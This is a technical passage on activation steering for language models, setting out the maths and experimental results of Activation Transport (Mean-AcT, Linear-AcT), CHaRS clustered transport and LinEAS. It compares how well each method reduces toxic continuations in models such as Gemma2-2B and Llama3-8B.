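$$T(a) = Q(F(a))$$

where $F(a)$ is the share of source values at or below $a$, and $Q$ returns the target value with that share at or below it. A value at the 30th percentile of the source goes to the 30th percentile of the target. The result holds for many cost functions, not only the square.

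The texts don't have to come in pairs, as they do in CAA, because sorting creates the pairs. Each coordinate is sorted separately, so a toxic sentence may be matched with one harmless sentence at the first coordinate and a different one at the second.

### Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT

Storing a full curve $T$ for each of 100,000 or more coordinates would take a lot of memory, and a few hundred texts give only a rough estimate of each curve. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore allow only straight lines. Mean-AcT adds the difference of means,

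$$T(a) = a + m_b - m_a$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means of the source and target values. Linear-AcT uses $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ and chooses $\omega$ and $\beta$ to minimise the squared error over the sorted pairs. This is ordinary linear regression of the sorted target values on the sorted source values, with the solution

$$\omega = \frac{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}\,\tilde b_{(i)}}{\sum_i \tilde a_{(i)}^2}, \qquad \beta = m_b - \omega m_a$$

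The subscript $(i)$ marks the $i$th smallest value and the tilde means that the set's mean has been subtracted.

In the example, $m_a = 2$ and $m_b = 6$. The centred values are −2, 0, 2 and −1, 0, 1, so $\omega$ = (2 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 5. Linear-AcT sends 0, 2 and 4 to 5, 6 and 7, which are the target values. Mean-AcT adds 4 and gives 4, 6 and 8. These have the right mean, but they are as spread out as before, and 8 is larger than any target value.

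Anyone implementing the method should take the formula from the published version. The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues has the target values in the denominator, which would give $\omega = 2$ in the example and map 0, 2 and 4 to 2, 6 and 10.

The effect of each edit can be measured by the average squared distance between sorted pairs, which is about 16.7 (50/3) before the edit, 0.67 after Mean-AcT and 0 after Linear-AcT. The gap between the means accounts for 16 of the original 16.7, and both methods remove it. Linear-AcT improves much on Mean-AcT only when the difference in spread between the two sets is not small compared with the gap between their means. Rodríguez and colleagues show that the spreads of toxic and non-toxic sentences do differ in Gemma2-2B, yet the two methods reduced toxicity about equally.

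The slope $\omega$ is closely related to the ratio of standard deviations, $\sigma_b/\sigma_a$, which is the optimal slope between two normal distributions. In general,

$$\omega = r\,\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_a}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the sorted source values and the sorted target values. If the two distributions have the same shape, $r$ is 1 and the slopes agree. Otherwise Linear-AcT makes the moved values slightly less spread out than the target. Two lists sorted in the same order can't have a negative correlation, so $\omega$ is never negative and a full-strength edit never reverses the order of the values.

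A straight line suits distributions with one peak, which Rodríguez and colleagues report for most activations. In their plots of toxic and non-toxic activations, the values moved by Linear-AcT overlap well with the target values. This is a fairly demanding check, since the plots show coordinates with a large remaining error. However, the paper defines its distributions over pooled values, so the plots don't show whether Linear-AcT moves the activations of single tokens to the right values.

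### Partial transport and the strength λ

The steering strength $\lambda$ sets how far a value travels towards its destination:

$$T(a, \lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, Linear-AcT moves each value halfway to its target. It sends 4, whose target is 7, to 5.5, and sends 0 and 2 to 2.5 and 4. The values stay unchanged at $\lambda = 0$ and reach their targets at $\lambda = 1$.

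Rodríguez and colleagues contrast this with additive steering, $a + \lambda\beta$, where $\lambda$ has no natural upper limit. If $\beta$ has length 1, or comes from a single pair of prompts, a strength of 1 has no particular meaning, so the user has to search for a good value. In their experiments, which also cover image generators, the best strength for ITI ranged from 1 to 8, depending on the model and task.

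The contrast is less sharp for methods that use a difference of means. With Mean-AcT, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(a + m_b - m_a)$ simplifies to $a + \lambda(m_b - m_a)$, which is additive steering. Strength 1 is meaningful here because the vector already has the length needed to move one mean to the other. CAA's vector is also an unscaled difference of means, so its strength can be interpreted the same way.

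The formula also allows $\lambda$ above 1, but with Linear-AcT the result soon stops making sense. In the example, $\lambda = 2$ gives $-a + 2(0.5a + 5) = 10$, so every value lands on 10, well outside the target set. When Rodríguez and colleagues induced concepts in Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT worked best at about 1, as the theory predicts. Mean-AcT worked best at about 2.5, so a full transport of the means is not always the most effective edit.

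A strength of 0.5 moves a coordinate's values half the distance, but this need not produce half as much of the behaviour, because the later layers can respond to that change in any way.

With a fixed strength, the edit is $(1 - \lambda + \lambda\omega)a + \lambda\beta$, or $0.75a + 2.5$ in the example at $\lambda = 0.5$. It adds no computation during generation, because a linear layer just before it can absorb the multiplier and the offset into its weights.

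### Older methods as restricted maps

Most earlier edits also have the form $\omega a + \beta$, so Rodríguez and colleagues describe them as simplified transport maps. If the source and target have the same standard deviation and shape, $\omega$ is 1 and Linear-AcT becomes Mean-AcT. A difference-of-means method is therefore optimal transport under the assumption that steering should change only the average. The table applies several rules to the example, ignoring differences in pooling.

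| Method | Edit | 0, 2 and 4 become |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd, from one pair with values 4 and 5 | Add 1 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Difference of means (CAA, Mean-AcT) | Add 4 | 4, 6, 8 |
| Det | Set to the target mean | 6, 6, 6 |
| AURA | None, because the source values are lower | 0, 2, 4 |
| Linear-AcT | Multiply by 0.5 and add 5 | 5, 6, 7 |

ActAdd's shift depends entirely on which pair the user picks. A pair with the values 0 and 7 would have given a shift of 7 instead of 1. Det gets the mean right but removes all variation.

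The comparison covers the formula of an edit but not its purpose. AURA, for instance, has no target distribution. If the example is reversed, so that 5, 6 and 7 are the toxic values and 0, 2 and 4 are the harmless ones, AURA sets all three toxic values to 0, while Linear-AcT multiplies them by 2 and subtracts 10, which gives the harmless values 0, 2 and 4.

### What separate maps leave out

Treating coordinates separately ignores any relationship between them. Suppose that two coordinates have the values (−1, −1) and (1, 1) in the source texts and (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in the target texts. Their signs always match in the source and always differ in the target. But each coordinate on its own takes the values −1 and 1 in both sets, so Linear-AcT leaves them unchanged. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate would turn the source values into the target values, but Linear-AcT can't make this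 flip because $\omega$ is never negative.

A map that multiplies the whole activation vector by a matrix can mix coordinates. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026), a study of image generation, notes that Linear-AcT can't rotate activations and trains a full-matrix map as another baseline. *SAKE* (2025), a method for editing facts a model has learned, also uses a full matrix $A$. It maps the last token's last hidden state $h$ to $Ah + b$, with $b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$, where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the source and target means. For normal distributions, the best such map has a known formula.

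The storage needed for full matrices grows quickly when a method edits many layers. In Gemma2-2B, Linear-AcT stores two numbers for each of 2,304 coordinates at 52 normalisation layers, which take up less than a megabyte in total. A full matrix at each layer would need 276 million numbers, or about 1.1 gigabytes. Data are another limit, because the formula for normal distributions depends on how every coordinate varies with every other, and 700 texts can vary along at most 699 of the 2,304 directions in a layer. Rodríguez and colleagues also cite the amount of data as a reason for treating coordinates as independent, and add that a joint map would slow text generation.

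Transporting each coordinate separately does not change Mean-AcT, since the difference of means is the same vector whether computed coordinate by coordinate or all at once. A joint map could have improved only the scaling in Linear-AcT.

### The observed range

Activation Transport edits every coordinate in the chosen layers, without scoring them or selecting the best ones. It relies on the fitted maps to make small edits where the two sets are similar. If a coordinate has the same distribution in both sets, its map should be close to $T(a) = a$.

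Because of sampling error, the estimated map usually shifts even an irrelevant coordinate in a random direction. Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences in each set for their concept-induction experiments, so the difference between the two means for such a coordinate has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/700}$, about 5% of a pooled value's standard deviation. This is minor, but with 32 sentences in each set the standard error would be 25%.

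The restriction applies to values. With the observed range switched on, the edit is

$$a' = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a) & \text{if } \min A \le a \le \max A \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is the set of source values. Storing the two limits doubles the memory.

The range rule matters most when the source is narrower than the target, which Rodríguez and colleagues say is typical when the aim is to suppress something. The slope is then above 1, so the map enlarges differences between values. In the reversed example, the map is $2a - 10$ and the observed range is 5 to 7. A value of 0 is typical of harmless text and needs no edit, and the rule leaves it unchanged because it falls outside that range. Without the rule, the map would send it to −10, far outside both sets.

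This protection works only where the two sets don't overlap. If toxic values run from 0 to 4 and harmless ones from 1 to 5, a harmless 3 lies inside the toxic range and moves like a toxic 3. Activation Transport treats an input as if it came from the source distribution. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption naive and attributes it to steering methods in general.

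The rule also creates a jump at each limit. In the original example, 4 moves to 7 while 4.1 stays unchanged, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart and in the opposite order. Later methods have kept the general idea. For example, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a "support gate" that leaves low-support activations unchanged, but applies it to whole activation vectors instead of single coordinates.

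To test the rule, Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma2-2B away from toxic output using nine ranges. The narrowest ran from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the source values. They widened it in steps to the 1st and 99th percentiles, then used the full observed range, and finally removed the limits. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity of any setting that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than one point. Removing the limits raised perplexity further. Without steering, perplexity was about 14.

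The sweep supports having some limit, but not this particular one. The choice of range depends partly on the one-point cut-off, and a stricter cut-off would favour a narrower range. Rodríguez and colleagues also tested nothing between the observed range and no limits, so a range one and a half times as wide as the observed one might remove more toxicity with acceptable side effects.

### Fitting the layers in order

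An edit changes the activations that all later layers receive, so maps fitted to the unedited model are based on values those layers won't receive during steering.

Suppose that a second layer passes on the first layer's coordinate unchanged. In the unedited model, the source values are 0, 2 and 4 at both layers, and the target values are 5, 6 and 7. Fitting both layers simultaneously gives two copies of the map $0.5a + 5$. The first copy sends the source values to the target values 5, 6 and 7, and the second applies the same correction again, moving them to 7.5, 8 and 8.5.

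Rodríguez and colleagues avoid this by fitting the layers in sequence:

1. Run the source and target texts up to the first edited layer and fit its maps.
2. Run the texts again with these maps in place, up to the next edited layer.
3. Fit that layer's maps to the new values, and continue in this way to the last layer.

In the two-layer example, the second layer receives 5, 6 and 7 from the source texts. These already match the target, so the layer's map does not change them. By the paper's estimate, collecting the activations takes twice as much computation as simultaneous fitting.

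Puzzlingly, the printed definition passes the target texts through the fitted maps as well as the source texts. In the example, with no range limit, this would move the target from 5, 6 and 7 to 7.5, 8 and 8.5, and the second layer's map would then move activations towards values that no unsteered text produces. The stated aim is to match the distribution of target texts in the original model, which requires running them without edits, as the joint method LinEAS does.

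The ablation compares sequential with simultaneous fitting on the toxicity task. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier labelled toxic and the perplexity on Wikipedia text. Without steering, Gemma2-2B had a toxicity of 4.08% and a perplexity of 13.98, and Llama3-8B had a toxicity of 5.80% and a perplexity of 9.06.

| Model | Method | Edited outputs | Toxic, simultaneous (%) | Toxic, sequential (%) | Perplexity, simultaneous | Perplexity, sequential |
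|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | Attention | 1.12 | 1.06 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | Attention | 0.97 | 0.90 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | Mean-AcT | Normalisation | 0.62 | 0.54 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | Normalisation | 0.65 | 0.56 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B | Mean-AcT | Attention | 1.40 | 1.38 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | Attention | 1.38 | 1.35 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

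Sequential fitting gave lower toxicity than simultaneous fitting in all six comparisons, but only by 0.02 to 0.09 points. The variation between runs was mostly several times as large, up to 0.44 points. Toxicity as judged by a language model was also lower in five of the six comparisons. Sequential fitting raised perplexity every time, by 0.10 to 0.25. One comparison used slightly different strengths, 0.9 for simultaneous fitting and 1 for sequential.

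Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that sequential fitting conditions the model more effectively than simultaneous fitting. A simpler explanation that fits the results equally well is that sequential fitting makes a slightly stronger edit, with a little less toxicity and a little more damage. Comparing the two methods at equal perplexity would distinguish these explanations. In the guide to their code, Rodríguez and colleagues also recommend sequential fitting and use simultaneous fitting only to make an example run faster.

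The direction of the difference is surprising, because simultaneous fitting corrects twice and should be stronger. Limiting edits to the observed range may explain it. In the two-layer example, simultaneous fitting gives the second layer a range of 0 to 4, so that layer doesn't move the edited values 5, 6 and 7 again. Sequential fitting recomputes the range from the edited values, so more of them can still be edited. Repeating the ablation without range limits would test this explanation.

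Sequential fitting still chooses each layer's maps without considering their effect on later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) write in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* that sequential fitting only partly resolves the inconsistencies between layers. Their method, LinEAS, fits all layers jointly instead.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) makes a different criticism, drawn from control theory. It treats the layers as successive moments in time and classifies Mean-AcT as proportional control, in which each correction is proportional to the current error. Such a controller leaves a steady-state error if something keeps pushing the system off course. Suppose every layer adds a new gap of 1 between source and target, and the edit removes half of the total gap. The gap then settles at 2 before each edit and 1 after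 it. This criticism is weaker at full strength, where the edit removes the whole gap between the means of the texts used for fitting at each layer.

### Text means and single tokens

Linear-AcT fits its maps to each text's mean activation but applies them to single tokens. A range computed from these means can therefore exclude some or even all of a text's tokens. Suppose a coordinate has the values 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the four tokens of a toxic sentence, and the means of the toxic sentences run from 1 to 3. The sentence's mean is 2, in the middle of the range, but all four tokens lie outside it, so the method edits none of them.

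This assumes that the method checks the range at each token. Rodríguez and colleagues compute the limits from pooled values and write that they transport only "new samples" within those limits, but they don't specify whether a sample is a token or a text. The guide to the code doesn't describe the check. The natural reading is that the method checks each token, because it has to edit activations before the text is finished, when the text's mean is still unknown.

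The paper doesn't estimate how many tokens the rule would skip, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose that a coordinate's values at different tokens are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean over $K$ tokens then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. Among 500 such means, the largest lies on average about 3.04 of these smaller standard deviations above the centre, and the smallest equally far below. The share of single tokens inside the range is therefore about

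$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{3.04}{\sqrt{K}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For texts of 25 tokens this is 46%, so the method would skip more than half of all values.

Tokens in real texts are not independent. If some texts have higher values throughout, the means of the texts differ more and the range widens. Let $\rho$ be the share of a coordinate's total variance that comes from differences between texts. The fraction $3.04/\sqrt{K}$ then becomes $3.04\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}$. The table gives the share of tokens inside the range.

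| Tokens per text | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 75% | 89% |
| 25 | 46% | 63% | 86% |
| 100 | 24% | 54% | 83% |

Even a modest difference between texts makes the problem much smaller. The shape of the distribution also matters. If a coordinate is close to its average at most tokens and very high at a few, more tokens would fall inside the range than the table suggests. But the method would then skip the most extreme tokens, which may carry the behaviour.

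If the rule skips many tokens, a strength of 1 no longer gives full transport. In the independent case with 25 tokens, Mean-AcT would add the difference of means at only 46% of tokens, and the average activation would move less than halfway to the target. The strength would still range from 0 to 1, but the effect of setting it to 1 would depend on the length of the texts used for fitting.

Under the model, the quantile sweep also has a large gap. With 25 independent tokens per text, the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of text means covers 36% of tokens, and the full observed range covers 46%. The next setting has no limits and covers all tokens, so the sweep would have skipped everything between 46% and 100%, where the best trade-off may lie. The rise in perplexity without limits does show that the observed range excludes some values that matter, but a few very large edits could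 have caused it as easily as many ordinary ones.

The slope $\omega$ can also be wrong when toxic and harmless texts differ in length, because the means of longer texts vary less. If the texts all have the same length, averaging shrinks both spreads by the same factor, and $\omega$ is right for single tokens too. Suppose instead that the tokens have the same distribution in both sets, but the toxic texts have 16 tokens each and the harmless ones 64. The harmless means are then half as spread out, so Linear-AcT fits $\omega = 0.5$ and halves the variation between tokens, although nothing needed correcting. Mean-AcT avoids this error because it doesn't rescale.

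Fitting on single tokens would remove the mismatch but can make the labels noisier. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues face the same choice with a classifier that sets the steering strength for each token. They train it on text averages because labelling every token of a toxic sentence as toxic would add noise. They accept that the average is not optimal but use it because it is more stable.

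The range doesn't have this difficulty, since it needs no labels for individual tokens. A program could fit the maps to text means and record each coordinate's smallest and largest single-token values during the same run, without extra storage. These limits would probably be too wide, because one unusual token can stretch them, so percentiles of the token values might work better. Counting how often generated tokens fall outside the current limits would show whether the change is worth making.

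## Clustered and learned transport maps

Linear-AcT's straight-line maps can't respond to combinations of coordinates, and such combinations may be what distinguishes a swear word from a comma. CHaRS divides the activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own displacement. LinEAS keeps the straight-line maps but trains them jointly across all layers. FLAS replaces them with a small network that moves each token's activation in several steps.

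### Transport between clusters

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept can take several forms. For example, toxic text includes insults, threats and obscenity. If their activations lie in different regions, a single shift may suit none of them.

CHaRS first splits the source activations into $k$ clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns every point to its nearest cluster centre and moves the centres until they settle. It does the same with the target activations. Source cluster $i$ has centre $a_i$ and contains a share $p_i$ of the source points, and target cluster $j$ has centre $b_j$ and contains a share $q_j$ of the target points.

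Next, CHaRS pairs the clusters. A transport plan is a table whose entry $P_{ij}$ gives the share of points that moves from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Row $i$ has to add up to $p_i$ and column $j$ to $q_j$. CHaRS uses the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|b_j - a_i\|^2 + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij}$$

The first term is the cost of moving the points. The second is an entropy term, which favours plans that spread each cluster over several targets and makes the problem quick to solve. Each source cluster goes to one or a few nearby targets when $\varepsilon$ is small, and to all the targets in proportion to their size when $\varepsilon$ is large.

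Each source cluster then gets one displacement, from its centre to the average of its targets' centres, weighted by the plan:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{p_i}\sum_j P_{ij}\,b_j - a_i$$

During generation, every token moves by a weighted mix of these displacements:

$$h' = h + s\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i, \qquad w_i(h) = \frac{p_i\,k_i(h)}{\sum_l p_l\,k_l(h)}, \qquad k_i(h) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h - a_i\|^2}{\sigma\,m(h)}\right)$$

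Here $s$ is the steering strength and $m(h)$ is the median squared distance from the token to the source centres. The routing weights $w_i$ are higher for large clusters and for clusters close to the token, and a smaller $\sigma$ gives closeness more influence. The formula follows the released code, where $\sigma$ is 1, and the scaling in the paper is slightly different.

Suppose that 75% of a coordinate's source values lie near 0 and 25% near 10, while 75% of its target values lie near 1 and 25% near 15. A sharp plan sends the first cluster from 0 to 1 and the second from 10 to 15. If $\sigma$ is small, a token near 0 therefore moves by about 1 and a token near 10 by about 5. A straight-line map could do the same for one coordinate, but clusters can also separate tokens by combinations of coordinates.

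Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting the layers in order for both methods.

| Model | Method | Toxic continuations (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | No steering | 2.93 | 14.40 | 53.03 |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67 | 14.62 | 51.77 |
| Gemma2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53 | 15.06 | 50.69 |
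| Llama3-8B | No steering | 4.80 | 9.17 | 65.52 |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93 | 9.32 | 64.64 |
| Llama3-8B | CHaRS | 1.23 | 9.85 | 64.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No steering | 3.43 | 10.13 | 74.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80 | 10.36 | 73.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03 | 10.61 | 73.41 |

Toxicity was 21% lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on Gemma, 36% lower on Llama and 43% lower on Qwen. The Gemma difference amounts to one or two continuations in 1,000 and is within the variation between runs. Abdullaev and colleagues report no loss of general ability compared with Linear-AcT or the unsteered model, but in their results CHaRS has the highest perplexity and the lowest MMLU accuracy on all three models. A slightly stronger edit would also lower toxicity, raise perplexity and reduce MMLU accuracy.

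The toxicity experiment has no difference-of-means baseline, so it can't show what the clusters add to a single vector. Mean-AcT reduced Gemma2-2B's toxicity by a larger proportion in the earlier Activation Transport experiments than CHaRS did here, though on a different sample of prompts.

### What the displacements average to

Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, compared CHaRS and related maps with the difference of means. The study begins with a proof that the displacements, averaged with the cluster shares as weights, always equal the difference of means:

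$$\sum_i p_i D_i = m_b - m_a$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means of all source and all target activations. The proof takes three steps:

1. Multiply the definition of $D_i$ by $p_i$. This cancels the fraction and gives $p_i D_i = \sum_j P_{ij} b_j - p_i a_i$.
2. Add this up over all source clusters. Each target centre $b_j$ now has the weight $\sum_i P_{ij}$, which is the total of column $j$ and so equals $q_j$. The result is $\sum_j q_j b_j - \sum_i p_i a_i$.
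3. Each centre is the mean of its cluster, so averaging the centres with the cluster shares as weights gives the mean of the whole set. The two sums are therefore $m_b$ and $m_a$.

In the example, the average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The source mean is 2.5 and the target mean is 4.5, so the difference of means is also 2.

The choice of plan doesn't affect the weighted average displacement, because every valid plan has the same row and column totals. For example, a fully blurred plan sends both clusters to the overall target mean of 4.5. The displacements become 4.5 and −5.5, and their weighted average is still 2.

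A clustered map can therefore differ from the difference of means only at tokens whose routing weights differ from the cluster shares. The table shows how far a token in the example moves at strength 1.

| Routing weights | Sharp plan | Blurred plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.25, equal to the shares | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| All on the first cluster | 1 | 4.5 |
| All on the second cluster | 5 | −5.5 |

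### CHaRS with its released settings

The CHaRS code for toxicity uses four clusters of mean-pooled texts. Makarov found that the routing weights hardly differ from the cluster shares with these settings. For a typical token in Gemma-2-2B or Granite-3.1-2B, the largest of the four $k_i$ is 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest.

This comes from fitting on text means and editing single tokens, the same mismatch as in Linear-AcT. The text means lie close together, and single tokens lie far from all of them. The distance from a typical token to the mean of the toxic texts is 1.8 to 3.6 times the distance between the two farthest-apart cluster centres. Tokens are therefore about equally far from all four centres, so every token gets nearly the same mix. The average movement differed from the difference of means by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length.

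When Makarov steered a single layer at strength 2, CHaRS and the mean-pooled difference of means produced identical continuations for 54% of prompts on Gemma and 46% on Granite.

Makarov also ran the original CHaRS code at every layer and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference of means at each layer. He used equivalence tests, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two methods are the same. To pass, the whole interval of plausible differences had to lie within margins he chose before the run, which were 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. The table gives the difference between CHaRS and Mean-AcT, with 90% intervals.

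| Model | Strength | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | −1.6 (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1 (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | −0.8 (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3 (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 0.5 | +3.1 (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 1 | +1.2 (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +0.9) |

The methods were equivalent in all eight tests. This is strong evidence that the clusters add little on these two models, but it doesn't cover Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where Abdullaev and colleagues reported their larger gains. Makarov fitted each method only once, so the intervals don't include the variation between fits. His edits also raised Gemma's perplexity on human-written text by about a quarter, several times the published increase on Wikipedia text, so the two set-ups may differ in an important way.

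### Fitting the clusters on tokens

The identity suggests how to build a map that differs from the difference of means. Makarov fitted one on up to 16 tokens from each text instead of text means. It has 32 clusters, a sharp transport plan, and a $\sigma$ of 0.1 instead of 1, so tokens go mostly to their nearest clusters.

He fitted these maps on 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, edited one middle layer of each model, and had the models continue 3,000 toxic prompts. Toxicity is the average probability that a classifier assigns to the toxic label. Without steering, it was 0.167 on Gemma and 0.213 on Granite. The table groups the results at strength 3 by how he pooled the fitting texts and compares each clustered map with the difference of means under the same pooling. An asterisk marks differences that remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

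| Model | Fitted on | Toxicity left by the difference of means | CHaRS settings, 4 clusters | Narrow routing, 32 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Text means | 0.0217 | +2% | not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B | Single tokens | 0.0246 | not tested | −39%* |
| Gemma-2-2B | Last token | 0.0080 | −10% | −38%* |
| Granite-3.1-2B | Text means | 0.0490 | +1% | not tested |
| Granite-3.1-2B | Single tokens | 0.0501 | not tested | −61%* |
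| Granite-3.1-2B | Last token | 0.0115 | −34%* | −25% |

With the CHaRS settings, clustering has no visible effect when text means are used, but with last tokens it leaves a third less toxicity on Granite. For the other maps, the effects of pooling and routing can't be separated from the table, because Makarov generated no text using text means with narrow routing. Measurements on the activations suggest that routing matters more. Narrowing $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 made the movement vary 9 to 10 times as much between tokens, while fitting on tokens instead of text means made it vary about 3 times as much.

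Last-token vectors also remove far more toxicity at the same strength, with or without clusters. They push harder per unit of strength, so this result isn't evidence that last tokens give a better direction.

Over three random starts of k-means, the token-fitted map left 37% to 39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite. The difference of means had already removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite, so these are reductions in a small remainder. In the main run, the classifier scored 50 of 3,000 continuations at 0.5 or more on Gemma with the difference of means and 26 with the token-fitted map. On Granite, the counts were 128 and 30. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly.

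At equal strength, the clustered map gave higher perplexity than the difference of means, mostly on Granite, where its median was 17% higher. But the difference of means reaches the same low toxicity only at a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite. At equal toxicity, the clustered map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

Makarov chose these settings after pilot runs on the same prompts, which probably inflates the results. The comments used for fitting and the classifier's training data also come from the same collection. Two classifiers trained on other data also showed the gain on Granite. On Gemma, one of them showed it only at strength 3, with a smaller difference of 9%, and the other showed no significant difference.

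### A nearly constant map that also gains

To test whether the map works better because it treats tokens differently, Makarov built a control from the same 32 clusters and the same plan, but with very wide routing and without multiplying the weights by the cluster shares. Every cluster then counts about equally, as in the example row with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so all tokens move by almost the same vector. This vector is no longer the difference of means.

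At strength 3, the control left 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. The token-dependent map did significantly better than the control on Granite, but not on Gemma. On Granite, it removed a further 32% of the toxicity that the difference of means had left. The two maps differ in routing width and the use of cluster shares, so even the Granite result doesn't isolate the effect of treating tokens differently.

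Part of the control's gain comes from a stronger push. Its vector reaches 10% further along the difference of means on Gemma and 4% further on Granite. If toxicity keeps falling at the rate seen between strengths 2 and 3, the extra length would remove about 17% of the remaining toxicity on Gemma and 5% on Granite. That is more than half of the control's gain on Gemma but only a small part on Granite, where the new direction seems to be better. A decisive test would add the token-dependent map's average movement to every token, but Makarov lists this among the tests he did not run.

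The clusters also don't correspond well to forms of toxicity such as threats and insults. Most of the largest ones contain function words and other frequent words, while those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. Compared with the single vector, the map pushes words typical of toxic comments only 1% to 6% further along the difference of means, and it pushes function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less.

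Narrow routing needs a sharp plan. When Makarov raised $\varepsilon$ 100-fold to the released code's setting and changed nothing else, the text broke down into repeated fragments at strength 3. The example may explain the breakdown. With a blurred plan, the displacements of 4.5 and −5.5 move both clusters to the same point, which removes differences between tokens that the model needs to write. Makarov proposes a similar explanation but hasn't tested it.

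### LinEAS and a learned support

In LinEAS, Rodríguez and colleagues train the maps of all layers with a single loss. Each map keeps the multiplier $\omega$ and the offset $\beta$ of Linear-AcT. During training, the source texts run through the model with all the edits in place, while the target texts run through the original model. The loss compares the two at every edited layer:

$$\mathcal{C} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde u^{(\ell)}_{j,(i)} - \tilde v^{(\ell)}_{j,(i)}\right)^2$$

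Here $\tilde u^{(\ell)}_{j,(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest value of coordinate $j$ at layer $\ell$ among $n$ edited source texts, and $\tilde v^{(\ell)}_{j,(i)}$ is the corresponding value among $n$ target texts. The loss uses the sorted matching of Activation Transport, summed over the whole model. Changing a map in an early layer changes the loss at all later layers, so training can weaken an early edit that would increase the loss at later layers.

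Joint training also makes it possible to learn the support. LinEAS can add a penalty to the loss:

$$\gamma\sum_\ell\Big[\lambda_1\big(\|\omega_\ell - \mathbf{1}\|_1 + \|\beta_\ell\|_1\big) + \lambda_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\|\omega_\ell - \mathbf{1}\|_2 + \|\beta_\ell\|_2\big)\Big]$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of coordinates in layer $\ell$ and $\gamma$ sets the overall weight of the penalty. The first part acts on single coordinates. After each training step, it pulls every multiplier towards 1 and every offset towards 0 by a fixed amount, and any that would overshoot stop exactly there. If the amount is 0.05, a multiplier of 1.2 becomes 1.15 and one of 1.03 becomes 1. A coordinate with a multiplier of 1 and an offset of 0 is unchanged, so it has left the support. The second part treats each layer's multipliers or offsets as a group and can switch off a whole layer.

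A coordinate stays in the support only if editing it reduces the loss enough to offset the penalty. Unlike separation scores such as AUROC, which are computed for each coordinate separately, this criterion accounts for the other edits and their effects on later layers. The criterion still measures how well the activations match, not whether the text is toxic.

In the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues used only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They omitted the penalty in the main comparison, so LinEAS edited essentially every coordinate in the chosen layers.

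| Model | Toxic, no steering (%) | Toxic, Linear-AcT (%) | Toxic, LinEAS (%) | Perplexity, no steering | Perplexity, Linear-AcT | Perplexity, LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 14.79 | 14.78 | 15.46 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 13.67 | 13.88 | 14.10 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 10.67 | 10.77 | 10.83 |
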